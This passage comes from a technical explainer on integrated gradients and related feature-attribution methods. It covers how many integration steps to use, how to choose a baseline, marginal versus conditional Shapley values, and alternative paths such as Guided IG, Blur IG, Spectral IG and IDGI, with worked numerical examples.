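With even spacing, the gap roughly halves at first each time the number of steps doubles, as the theory of endpoint rules predicts, and then falls somewhat faster. The average gap is still at least 5% at 128 steps. Better placement helps most when there are few steps and gives no advantage at 128. It helps more on a path that starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it, where 16 optimized points have the same gap as 64 evenly spaced ones, 0.27.

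All of these figures are gaps, so they have the limitation described above, and the errors of individual pixels could be larger. Swain and Singhi also tested how quickly the model's score rises when the highest-ranked pixels are added first. They found improvements of up to 20%, which is indirect evidence that the values for individual pixels improved too.

### Why step counts differ so much

Recent papers use anything from 4 steps to 1,000, and one uses over 3,000 random samples. Much of this spread comes from the models.

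*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026), a tool for inspecting weather and ocean forecasting models, uses 4 steps by default, which is at the low end. For the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, 4 steps accounted for a median of 96% of the total difference. For a forecast during Hurricane Laura, they accounted for 99.4% of the difference in temperature and 98.8% in precipitation. The weather model copies the previous state of the target variable directly to the output and adds a correction. The copied part is linear and needs only one step, which may explain why so few steps are enough.

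Lucatelli and colleagues also ran the doubling test, using the correlation between the contributions at m and at 2m steps. If all contributions are too small by the same factor, the completeness gap shows it but the correlation doesn't. Errors that cancel out don't affect the gap, but they usually lower the correlation, so the two tests work well together. At 4 steps the correlation was already high, but the gap sometimes exceeded 5%. The researchers chose 4 steps as the default to keep the tool fast, but suggest 8 for users with a graphics processor.

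Language models need far more steps. For a translation model, Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) tested between 100 and 1,500 steps on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The completeness gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen's gap fluctuated more and took more steps to settle, so the paper used 1,000 for it. Wang and Atanasova suggest that architectural differences may be the cause, but didn't test this.

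Wang and Atanasova needed only the five most important words of each input, so they might have been able to use fewer steps by checking whether those five words stayed the same as the number of steps changed. Their method requires considerable computation because it computes contributions separately for each token of the answer. With 500 steps, a three-token answer takes 1,500 forward and backward passes.

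The number of steps needed also depends on which output is being explained. Suppose a single feature moves from 0 to 1 and the logit is 20x − 10. One step is exact for the logit because it is linear. The probability rises from almost 0 to almost 1, with nearly all of the rise in the middle of the line. Four midpoints recover 71% of that rise and eight recover 99%, but a sharper rise would need more points.

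Random sampling also increases the number of steps needed. Achara and colleagues explain a language model's uncertainty about its answer using Expected Gradients, in which each sample combines a random baseline with a random position on the line. They used 512 samples for SmolLM3-3B and three sets of 1,024 for Llama-2-7B. As with SmoothGrad, halving the error takes about four times as many samples. For x1 in the example function, the slope at a random position is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even with a single baseline, reducing the typical error to 5% takes about 400 random positions. By comparison, the error is 20% with ten right endpoints and 10% with twenty.

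### When to stop

A practical procedure for a new model is:

1. Decide which numbers have to be accurate. If the result will be a score per word or per image region, add up the contributions within each word or region before comparing them.
2. Set a tolerance, such as 5% of the largest absolute contribution. Percentages of each feature's own value are too strict for features close to zero.
3. Start with the trapezoid rule and 16 intervals, and record the contributions and the completeness gap.
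4. Double the number of intervals, reusing the gradients from the previous round.
5. Stop when the gap is within the tolerance and no contribution has changed by more than the tolerance in two successive doublings.

The second doubling guards against a step count that looks accurate by chance. If the compute budget runs out first, the results should include the size of the last change, which is a rough estimate of the remaining error. With thousands of inputs, it is enough to run the procedure on a sample and use a step count that works for the hardest inputs in it. Recording the gap for every input takes almost no extra computation and shows which ones need more steps.

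The Captum library uses 50 steps and the Gauss-Legendre rule by default. Users can switch to left, right, midpoint or trapezoid sums, and can split the steps into smaller batches if they don't all fit in memory. The library returns the completeness gap only on request and as a difference in output, so users have to divide it by the total difference in output between the input and the baseline to get a percentage.

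The default of 50 Gauss-Legendre steps is more than enough for a smooth function with moderate curvature, but it may not be enough for a deep image classifier. Gauss-Legendre points are densest at the two ends of the line, but around α = 0.1, where the gradients of InceptionV3 changed fastest, they are only about 6% denser than evenly spaced points. The simplest check is to run the attribution again with 100 steps and compare the contributions.

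## Choosing the baseline

Software can approximate integrated gradients as closely as needed by using enough steps, but their exact values depend on the baseline, x'. An applicant with a low credit score might want to know why their score is below the average customer's, or below that of a colleague with the same salary. The analyst chooses which question to answer by choosing x'. As noted in the first section, this choice changes the true differences, so a resulting change in the contributions isn't an estimation error.

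So far, the example has used the baseline (0, 0, 0), where the function's output is 0. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the output there is 1 − 0 + 2·0.5·0.5² = 1.25, so the total difference for the input (1, 1, 1) falls from 3 to 1.75.

| Estimator | Baseline value of each feature | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
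| Gradient times difference | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Gradient times difference | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| IG | 0 | 0.5 | 1.167 | 1.333 | 3 |
| IG | 0.5 | 0 | 0.583 | 1.167 | 1.75 |

Each feature is half as far from the new baseline as it was from the old one. The gradient times difference scores therefore halve exactly, because that method never runs the model on the baseline. The occlusion score for x3 falls only from 2 to 1.5, because three quarters of the increase in x3² from 0 to 1 occurs between 0.5 and 1.

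The IG value of x1 falls from 0.5 to 0. At the new baseline, x1 + x2 is already 1, so the first part of the function is at its maximum along the whole line and there is no increase to divide between x1 and x2. Both values are correct, and using more integration steps would not make them agree.

### Features that equal their baseline value

Gradient times input can never highlight a black ball when 0 encodes black, as noted in the section on gradients. IG and occlusion likewise assign zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, because IG multiplies by x_i − x'_i, which is zero, and occlusion replaces the value with itself.

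*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a health model that correctly treats very low blood sugar as dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, the reading gets an attribution of zero for the high-risk prediction, although such a level would be fatal. Likewise, in images, any single-colour baseline gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour. With a black baseline, for example, the paper's IG map for a photo of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal.

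If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, blood sugar correctly gets a contribution of zero, because the two values are the same. The analyst's mistake is using that baseline for the comparison. Features close to their baseline values also tend to get low scores, which makes the baseline's effect easy to miss.

### Black, blurred and noisy images

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the contributions add up to roughly the output itself. They add that the baseline should contain no signal. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photo of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is exactly zero. If that photo were the baseline for explaining a photo of an elephant, the contributions could include artefacts of the altered photo. A black image and an image of random noise both avoid this problem, though Sundararajan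 and colleagues note that black may show edges more cleanly.

A vector of zeros isn't always black, however. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour of the training images before passing the pixels to the network. Zeros then represent a uniform greyish image, and black pixels have negative values. Anyone who uses a library's default baseline of zero should check which colour it represents.

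Sturmfels and colleagues compare four alternatives to a single colour. The maximum-distance baseline moves each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is farther, so every pixel differs from its baseline by at least half the range. This removes the blind spot, but the result is a crude negative of the photo, which contains too much information about the original to represent its absence.

A blurred copy of the photo matches most people's idea of missing information. However, blurring barely changes a pixel that is similar to its neighbours, so the attribution map favours edges and fine texture. The middle of a large black object stays black when blurred, so it receives almost no attribution, as it would with a black baseline.

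A baseline of uniform noise favours no colour. But in a single noise image, some pixels will happen to be close to their values in the photo, and these receive almost no credit. Averaging the contributions over many noise images reduces the effect of these chance matches.

The fourth alternative uses the photo itself with added Gaussian noise as the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues point out its similarity to SmoothGrad, which also averages gradients over noisy copies. In a linear model, the contribution of feature i is its weight times x_i − x'_i. Noise centred on x_i makes that difference average out to zero, so every feature gets a contribution of zero, apart from sampling error and the effect of clipping the noise to the pixel range.

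### Text, tables and matched inputs

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, are all zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the limiting case. They concede that this baseline isn't a valid input, since no word has a zero vector. For a translation model, they kept the start and end markers of the sentence unchanged in the baseline, so the markers can't receive any credit.

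Another option is the embedding of the padding token, a filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long. The model at least stores this vector. But models normally mask padding so that it can't affect the other tokens. Without the mask, the output may depend on a vector that training never adjusted.

For tables of measurements, analysts often use the mean of each feature. In a linear model, each feature's contribution is then easy to interpret as its share of the deviation from the average prediction. However, the means together may describe an impossible case, such as a person whose value for holding a driving licence is 0.3, when the only real values are 0 and 1. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this problem for physical systems, where the mean state may never occur, especially when there are many variables. The paper tests IG on Lorenz-63, a three-variable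 system whose state loops around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, IG assigned little importance to all three variables near the centre of the system's range. The blind spot may explain part of this, because states near the mean differ little from the baseline.

A matched counterfactual is a realistic input that differs from x in the respect of interest. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses one as the baseline to explain a classifier of tissue slides. According to the paper, zeros may have an unintended meaning for the network, the mean leans towards the more common class, and a random sample may belong to the same class as the slide. For a slide with a tumour, the method draws the baseline from tumour-free slides, and the paper reports clearer attribution maps.

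Attributions are easier to interpret when the baseline closely matches the input. A tumour-free slide from another patient may also differ in staining or tissue type, and those differences then receive part of the attribution. If the baseline and input differ in only one feature, occlusion and IG both attribute the whole difference in output to that feature. In the example function, the baseline (1, 1, 0) changes only x3, which receives the whole difference of 2. Researchers who study the components of language models use pairs of nearly identical prompts for the same reason, but someone has to construct the pairs, and each pair covers only one comparison.

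### Averaging over training examples

Often no single case is the obvious comparison. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced, average IG over many baselines drawn from a distribution, usually the training data:

EG_i = average over x' and α of (x_i − x'_i) · ∂F/∂x_i(x' + α(x − x'))

Each draw pairs a random baseline with a random position α, so one set of draws is enough to average over both. The contributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Suppose half the baselines for the example function are (0, 0, 0) and half are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The expected gradients are then the average of the two IG results, (0.25, 0.875, 1.25), which add up to 3 − 0.625 = 2.375. IG from the average baseline, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), gives a different result, (0.25, 0.906, 1.313), which adds up to 2.469.

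Each draw takes one forward and one backward pass. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws per image and found that the sum converges more slowly than ordinary IG does with the same number of gradients. In the example, the estimate of 0.25 for x1 still has a typical error of 8% after 500 draws. Reducing that to 5% takes 1,200 draws, three times as many as with the zero baseline alone, because half the draws start from a baseline that gives x1 no credit. When there are only a few baselines, running ordinary IG from each one and averaging the results takes less compute.

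Averaging over baselines also weakens the blind spot, since a black pixel will differ from the same pixel in most training photos, but it doesn't remove the blind spot entirely. In a linear model, expected gradients give exactly the same result as the mean baseline, so a feature at its average value gets zero attribution.

Path-sampled integrated gradients, the method of Kamalov and colleagues from the section on averaging gradients, also average over baselines, but all of them lie on the line between one original baseline and the input. The gradient at position α counts only for baselines that lie before it. If the baselines are evenly spread, these make up a fraction α of the total, so the gradient gets the weight α. Software can therefore compute the average without random draws, using the same amount of computation as ordinary IG. For the example function, the result is (0.125, 0.625,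 1). These contributions add up to 1.75, which is the function's output at the input (3) minus its average output along the line (1.25).

The analyst still has to choose where the line starts, although Kamalov and colleagues present the method as solving the problem of choosing a baseline. A feature with the same value in the input and the original baseline has that value everywhere on the line, so its contribution is still zero.

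### Whether tests favour one baseline

Sturmfels and colleagues computed attribution maps for 1,000 photos that the classifier Inception V4 had labelled correctly. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the logit fell. Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did just as well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that scores depend partly on how closely a baseline resembles the test's method of removing pixels. When the researchers instead covered a box around the centre of each map's highlighted area, every baseline did about equally well and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because most photos have their subject in the middle.

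The comparison used 500 samples for every method, although single-colour baselines need fewer to converge, so it doesn't account for differences in compute. It also covered only one blur width and one noise level.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters for three methods. The next section covers Guided IG and Spectral IG, which take other paths from the baseline to the input. The scores come from a ResNet18 classifier on 500 ImageNet photos, and higher is better.

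| Method | Zero | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For plain integrated gradients (IG), replacing the all-zero baseline with a blurred copy of the input nearly doubled the score. But each method did best with a different baseline, so results for one method don't reliably show which baseline suits another.

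Judging the maps by eye is also an unreliable way to choose a baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits in which they had set the brightness of the top left corner to reveal the digit. An edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a convincing outline of the digit. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it.

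### Choosing by input or by output

Two papers from 2026 reject the recommendation of Sundararajan and colleagues in opposite ways. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that the analyst should choose the baseline by looking at the input alone. Their main example is DETR, a model that returns a class score and box coordinates for each object it finds in a photo. DETR still returns boxes and scores for a completely black image, so its output for that image isn't near zero. They conclude that any image can serve as the baseline, as long as users read the contributions as explaining the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

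Completeness supports this, since it holds for every baseline. Cui and Fan also recommend an all-zero image as the closest match to how people and models perceive pictures, but their case for this is weaker. They ignore the blind spot for black objects, and their experiments use no other baseline. They measure the completeness gap. On 1,194 photos, the gap for the class logit was 2.66 when they attributed the logit to features from an early part of DETR and 0.50 for features from a later part. These results show how hard the integration is at each stage, but they don't show how suitable the baseline is.

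*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) instead defines the absence of information by the classifier's output, as a predicted probability of 1/C for each of the C classes. The algorithm changes the input step by step until the prediction is roughly uniform, and adds up the gradients along the way. The analyst doesn't have to specify a baseline image, and can choose another target prediction, such as a tie between two classes.

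As the microscope photo illustrates, tiny changes can alter a network's prediction without removing anything a person would recognize, so an image with a uniform prediction may still show the object clearly. Martino and Tschiatschek add terms that keep the changes smooth across the image, and the method did worse on most of their measures without these terms. The algorithm can also stop before the prediction is uniform, and the contributions then explain the difference from the prediction at that point.

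Martino and Tschiatschek compared their method with ten others on six image classifiers. It did best on five in a test of whether the contributions of inserted pixels match the rise in the model's confidence. For ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for IG. In the more common tests, which depend only on the ranking of the pixels, a method based on blurring scored best, although they suggest that this may be because the tests also blur pixels. When they slightly altered the image, IG's estimates changed less than their method's on four of the six classifiers. The results support defining the baseline by the output as a workable option for image classifiers, but don't show that it generally gives better explanations.

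### Inputs unlike the training data

Occlusion runs the model on mixtures of real and baseline values, and IG runs it on blends of the real input and the baseline. A photo with a grey square in it, or at 10% of its normal brightness, may resemble nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that changing some pixels can lower a score simply because the new image is unnatural. Similarly, Sarpong and Commey point out that the first part of the line from a zero baseline can lie outside the region the training data covers, where training did not constrain the gradients.

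Even when the baseline is realistic, points on the straight line between it and the input may not be. The midpoint between two photos, for example, looks like a double exposure. Some methods instead follow a curved path that stays near the data. But even on a realistic path, a partial derivative describes the effect of changing one feature alone, and that change may be unrealistic.

Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, so that x1 and x2 are always equal. Model A computes x1 and Model B computes 11·x1 − 10·x2, so they agree on every case in the data. The straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) contains only points where x1 = x2, yet IG gives (1, 0) for Model A and (11, −10) for Model B. Occlusion gives the same values. These attributions correctly describe the two formulas, but the difference between the formulas affects predictions only when x1 and x2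 differ, for example because one of two sensors fails.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

An analyst can draw replacement values for a removed feature from the data in two ways. Marginal replacement draws from all cases, while conditional replacement draws only from cases that match the remaining features. If x1 and x2 are always equal and x2 is 1, conditional replacement always fills in 1 for x1, but marginal replacement sometimes fills in 0, creating a combination that never occurs.

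Lundberg and Lee defined the values in their attribution package, SHAP, with conditional replacement and used the marginal version as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation for features that depend on each other. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that this was a mistake because the marginal version was already correct.

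Their example is Model A, with x1 and x2 each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output at (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is ½, so the two features' contributions must sum to ½. The table shows the Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over both orders of fixing the features at their input values. It also includes Model B to show what the choice of baseline depends on.

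| Model | Marginal: x1, x2 | Conditional: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: x1 | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| B: 11·x1 − 10·x2 | 5½, −5 | ¼, ¼ |

With conditional replacement, x2 gets half the credit in Model A, although the model doesn't use it. Because x2 determines x1, x2 gets credit for information that reaches the output only through x1.

Janzing and colleagues explain the error in causal terms. They distinguish the real properties of an object from the numbers entered into the model. The properties may cause one another in complicated ways, but the output depends only on the numbers. To find the effect of one number, the analyst sets it by hand. Doing so gives no information about the other numbers, so they keep their usual joint distribution. This is marginal replacement. The argument requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

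They also tested both versions on linear models, where they took the correct contribution to be the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. Marginal replacement came closer to that value on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data. This can't settle the dispute, because the formula is the marginal value for a linear model, and someone who prefers the conditional definition wouldn't accept it as the correct contribution.

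Conditional replacement has the advantage of evaluating the model only on realistic combinations, so it can't distinguish Model A from Model B. That is useful if their behaviour on impossible inputs is irrelevant, but it is a defect if the analyst wants to know what the model computes. Sturmfels and colleagues describe this as a choice between being true to the data and being true to the model. A doctor who wants to know which symptoms carry information about a disease may prefer an explanation that is true to the data, while a developer looking for a bug, or an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature, needs one that is true to the model.

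Sundararajan and Najmi raised another objection, which applies to both versions. For x1 + x2 at (2, 2), the two features can receive different contributions if one is usually 2 and the other is usually 1, even though the function treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues replied that this is reasonable, because the feature with the more unusual value moves the output further from its average.

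The causal argument for marginal replacement is convincing when the goal is to explain what a model does with its inputs, and marginal replacement is also simpler to compute. Expected gradients follow the same principle, since they draw baselines without regard to x. Some of the resulting inputs will be unrealistic, so it is best to merge strongly dependent features into one group and replace them together.

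### A procedure for choosing

1. State the comparison in words before running anything, for example "compared with the average applicant" or "compared with the same sentence about another city". If it isn't clear what the baseline stands for, the contributions will be hard to interpret.
2. Run the model on the baseline and record the output. If a classifier is already 60% confident in the class on a black image, the contributions explain only the rise from 60%.
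3. Look for features that are equal or close to their baseline values. A low score for these features isn't evidence that the model ignores them.
4. Repeat the attribution with one or two other reasonable baselines, and make sure they differ from the first on the features that matter. White is a useful second choice after black, because neither has the other's blind spot. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) pairs a flat signal of zeros with noise that has the mean and variance of real brain recordings but none of their patterns over time.
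5. Report the total difference for each baseline and say which contributions change.

For the example function, x3 has the largest IG value and x2 the second largest with either baseline, (0, 0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Changing from the first baseline to the second raises the share of x3 from 44% to 67%, so a report shouldn't give it as a single figure. The share of x1 falls from 17% to zero, because x1 contributes only when x1 + x2 is below 1 at the baseline.

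## Choosing the path

Even after the analyst has fixed the input and the baseline, there are many ways to move from one to the other. Integrated gradients (IG) moves all the features together in a straight line, but any continuous path γ(α) with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x gives a contribution for each feature:

contribution of feature i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(γ(α)) · γ_i'(α) dα

Here γ_i'(α) is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. On the straight line it is always x_i − x'_i, which gives the IG formula. The earlier proof of completeness works for any such path, so the contributions always add up to the total difference, and we can't use completeness to choose between paths.

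As shown earlier, moving the example function's features one at a time gives contributions of (1, 0, 2) in numerical order and (0, 3, 0) in reverse order, while the straight-line path gives (½, 7/6, 4/3).

A path can leave the region between baseline and input. Suppose x3 first rises to 10, then x2 rises to 1, x3 falls back to 1, and x1 rises to 1. The contributions are (0, 201, −198), which also add up to 3. But x3 gets a negative contribution, although raising it never lowers the output when the features are between 0 and 1. Monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, avoid such results.

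The path affects only how integrated gradients divides interactions among the features. If the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every path gives the same contributions.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the payoff of a cooperative game among the players. For a model with a fixed baseline, a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features can move from baseline to input (six orders for three features).

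| Order | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | 3/2 | 1 |

The feature that moves last in an order receives its occlusion value, and the one that moves first receives its independent effect. The average over orders splits each joint effect equally among the features involved. IG also splits the joint effect of x1 and x2 equally here, but because x3 is squared, it divides the 2 from 2·x2·x3² into 2/3 for x2 and 4/3 for x3. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree on sums of separate functions and on plain products such as x1·x2·x3, whatever the baseline.

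The two methods are the extreme cases of a procedure that moves each feature in k equal steps and averages over all orders of those steps. One method is the case k = 1, and the other is the limit as k grows. For the example function, the contribution of x3 is 4/3 − 1/(3k), which is 1 at k = 1 and approaches 4/3 as k grows.

| Steps per feature | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
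| 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited (IG) | 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.33 |

When the features change in many small steps in random order, they all stay at about the same fraction of the way to their input values, so a typical path stays close to the straight line. As the steps shrink, the attributions approach the Aumann-Shapley value, which economists use to divide a project's cost among participants with different demands. IG applies the same formula to a model.

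The Shapley value is the better choice for features with no meaningful intermediate values. For the 0-or-1 flag x3 discussed earlier, the Shapley value assigns 1 each to x2 and x3 whether the model computes 2·x2·x3² or 2·x2·x3.

For other features, the choice is less clear. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives (1, 0). The Shapley value gives (½, ½), because the output rises only when the second feature is added, and each feature is added second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. One argument against IG here is that a small change in the input can move all the credit from one feature to the other. IG gives x1 all the credit at (1, 1.01) and x2 all the credit at (1.01, 1), while the Shapley value stays at ½ each.

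IG usually takes less computation than the Shapley value. An exact Shapley value can require the model's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of n features, and even switching the features from baseline to input in a single order takes about n runs. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, that is 10,000 runs per order, while Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradients for IG. They also suspect that the Shapley value produces artefacts because some of its mixtures of input and baseline look like nothing in the training data. But the Shapley value needs no gradient, so it also works for decision trees. Feng, Zhou and colleagues recommend it for tables of data for this reason, after finding only moderate differences between the methods in two small simulations.

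### Axioms for the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line in two steps. They first cited a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 in the literature on cost sharing. As they state it, path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness and three other axioms:

- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function receive the same contributions.
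- **Linearity:** the contributions for a·F + b·G are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output receives zero.

They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. If they also have the same input value and the same baseline value, they should receive equal contributions.

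Later work corrected both steps. The Shapley value satisfies all the axioms in the first step, but it averages over paths rather than using a single one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn present the repaired theorem, which they had proved with Huang in 2022. It adds an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no contribution may be negative if the output never falls on any monotone path from baseline to input. This rules out results like (0, 201, −198). Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, the axiom allows exactly the weighted averages over monotone paths. The theorem holds for smooth functions and extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along kinks.

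Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples to the second step. Symmetry only constrains features with equal values, so a method can use the straight line when any two features match and another path when none do, such as changing the features one at a time in numerical order. For x1·x2 with a zero baseline, this method gives (½, ½) at (1, 1) but (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01).

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that contributions stay the same when a feature changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The analyst can then rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so all features share the same start and end values and the path must have the same shape for every input. For x1·x2, the contribution of x1 is the area under the path in a plot of x2 against x1, and the contribution of x2 is the area above it. These areas are unequal if the path bulges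 to one side. A path with equal bulges on both sides gives equal contributions for x1·x2, but not for a symmetric function that changes only near one of the bulges. Among single monotone paths, only the straight line gives equal contributions for every symmetric function.

These axioms still don't favour IG over the Shapley value:

| Requirement | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Yes | Yes |
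| Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Yes | Yes |
| A single path | Yes | No |
| Proportionality | Yes | No |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Yes | No |

This version of the argument depends on requiring a single path, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify on the grounds that it takes little computation. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't show that the contributions are more correct.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove results that don't assume a path. One uses an axiom called proportionality, which requires contributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. Investors whose joint return depends only on the total invested would be paid the same way. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 3), proportionality gives (¼, ¾), while the Shapley value gives (½, ½). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more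 natural for cost sharing than for models. Either feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1 in this example, so an equal split seems at least as reasonable.

Another result uses symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if the slope in one feature is never greater than the slope in another, the first feature's contribution per unit of change is not greater either. The slopes for x1 and x2 in the same example are equal everywhere, so this axiom also forces (¼, ¾). Someone who only cares whether a feature is present or absent has no reason to accept this axiom, because it depends on slopes at intermediate values. A further theorem assumes that a product's contribution is split among its features in proportion to their exponents, as IG does. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

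### Moving low-gradient features first

Most people who propose other paths defend them with tests on images. A better score on these tests doesn't mean that a method has estimated IG more accurately. With the same baseline, the attributions from any two paths add up to the same total difference in the model's output, and they differ only in how they divide the interactions among the features.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues) tries to avoid the large gradients that add noise to image maps. At each step, Guided IG computes the gradient. Among the features that haven't reached their input values, it then moves only those with the smallest absolute partial derivatives, typically the lowest 10%, towards the input. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel. The path must also pass through anchors, which are points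 on the straight line, so that it doesn't stray too far from that line.

In the example function, x3 has a slope of 0 at the baseline, so Guided IG moves it first. The slopes are then 1 for x1 and 3 for x2, so x1 moves next and x2 last, which gives contributions of (1, 2, 0). IG gives x3 the largest contribution and occlusion gives it 2, but Guided IG gives it 0 because x3 moves while x2 is still zero.

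Guided IG also violates linearity because its path depends on the model. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), both features move together and each get a contribution of ½. Adding 0.01·x1 to the function makes x2 move first, and the contributions become (1.01, 0), whereas IG would give (0.51, 0.5).

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the maps with objects that people had marked in the images. The score is the probability that a random pixel inside the marked area ranks above a random pixel outside it, so ranking pixels at random would score about 0.5.

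| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Guided IG did better than IG on ordinary photos, but without anchors it did worse than an edge detector on retina scans. The edge detector doesn't use the model and still did better than IG on Open Images, so the score partly measures how well a map outlines objects. A high score doesn't establish that the model used the pixels the map highlights.

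In a second test, Kapishnikov and colleagues added up each pixel's contributions around closed loops of three images, where they argue the correct total is zero. On Inception, the mean squared error of Guided IG was about a quarter of IG's. But the error isn't scaled by the size of the contributions, so a method that gives smaller values everywhere would also have a lower error.

### Adding detail gradually

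Blur IG starts with an image so blurred that no detail remains and gradually sharpens it. Each pixel's contribution is its gradient times its change in value, added up over the path. Because the starting image differs from IG's usual black baseline, the contributions add up to a different change in the model's output. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't separate the effect of the path from the effect of the baseline.

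*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* keeps the black baseline but also adds coarse structure first. It uses singular value decomposition to write the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, then adds the strongest patterns first, with some overlap between them. Computing a map took 16% longer than with IG.

The paper scores each method by its insertion score minus its deletion score, both of which later sections explain. On ImageNet with ResNet18, IG scored 0.159, Guided IG 0.251, Blur IG 0.312 and Spectral IG 0.342. Spectral IG was best in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. The paper cautions that its path, though mathematically optimal, doesn't guarantee faithful contributions.

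Such rankings depend on the test. With Inception V3 on ImageNet, the Spectral IG paper reports insertion scores of 0.396 for Blur IG and 0.307 for IG. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, found the opposite order when they inserted pixels into a black image, with 0.305 for Blur IG and 0.348 for IG.

The spectral path can also give different contributions to pixels that play the same role in the model. Take a two-by-two image with values 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. Its strongest pattern has values of about 1.17 and 0.72 in the top row and 0.72 and 0.45 in the bottom row, and the second pattern corrects these to the true values. If the model multiplies the top two pixels and the path adds one pattern after the other, their contributions are 0.28 and 0.72, although both pixels rise from 0 to 1 and play the same role. The paper proves only that contributions rotate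 or flip with the image when such a rotation or flip never changes the model's output. The bottom-right pixel also rises to 0.45 and returns to 0, so it can receive credit even though it is black in both the starting and final images, which cannot happen on the straight line.

### Keeping the path but changing the shares

Yang and colleagues propose IDGI, a method that can use any of these paths. At each step, it divides the change in output among the features in proportion to their squared partial derivatives. They argue that movement at right angles to the gradient doesn't change the output, so the contributions from it are noise. With the straight line and Inception V3, IDGI raised the insertion score from 0.348 to 0.478 and the score for locating the object from 0.679 to 0.811. It improved both scores on all 11 classifiers they tested.

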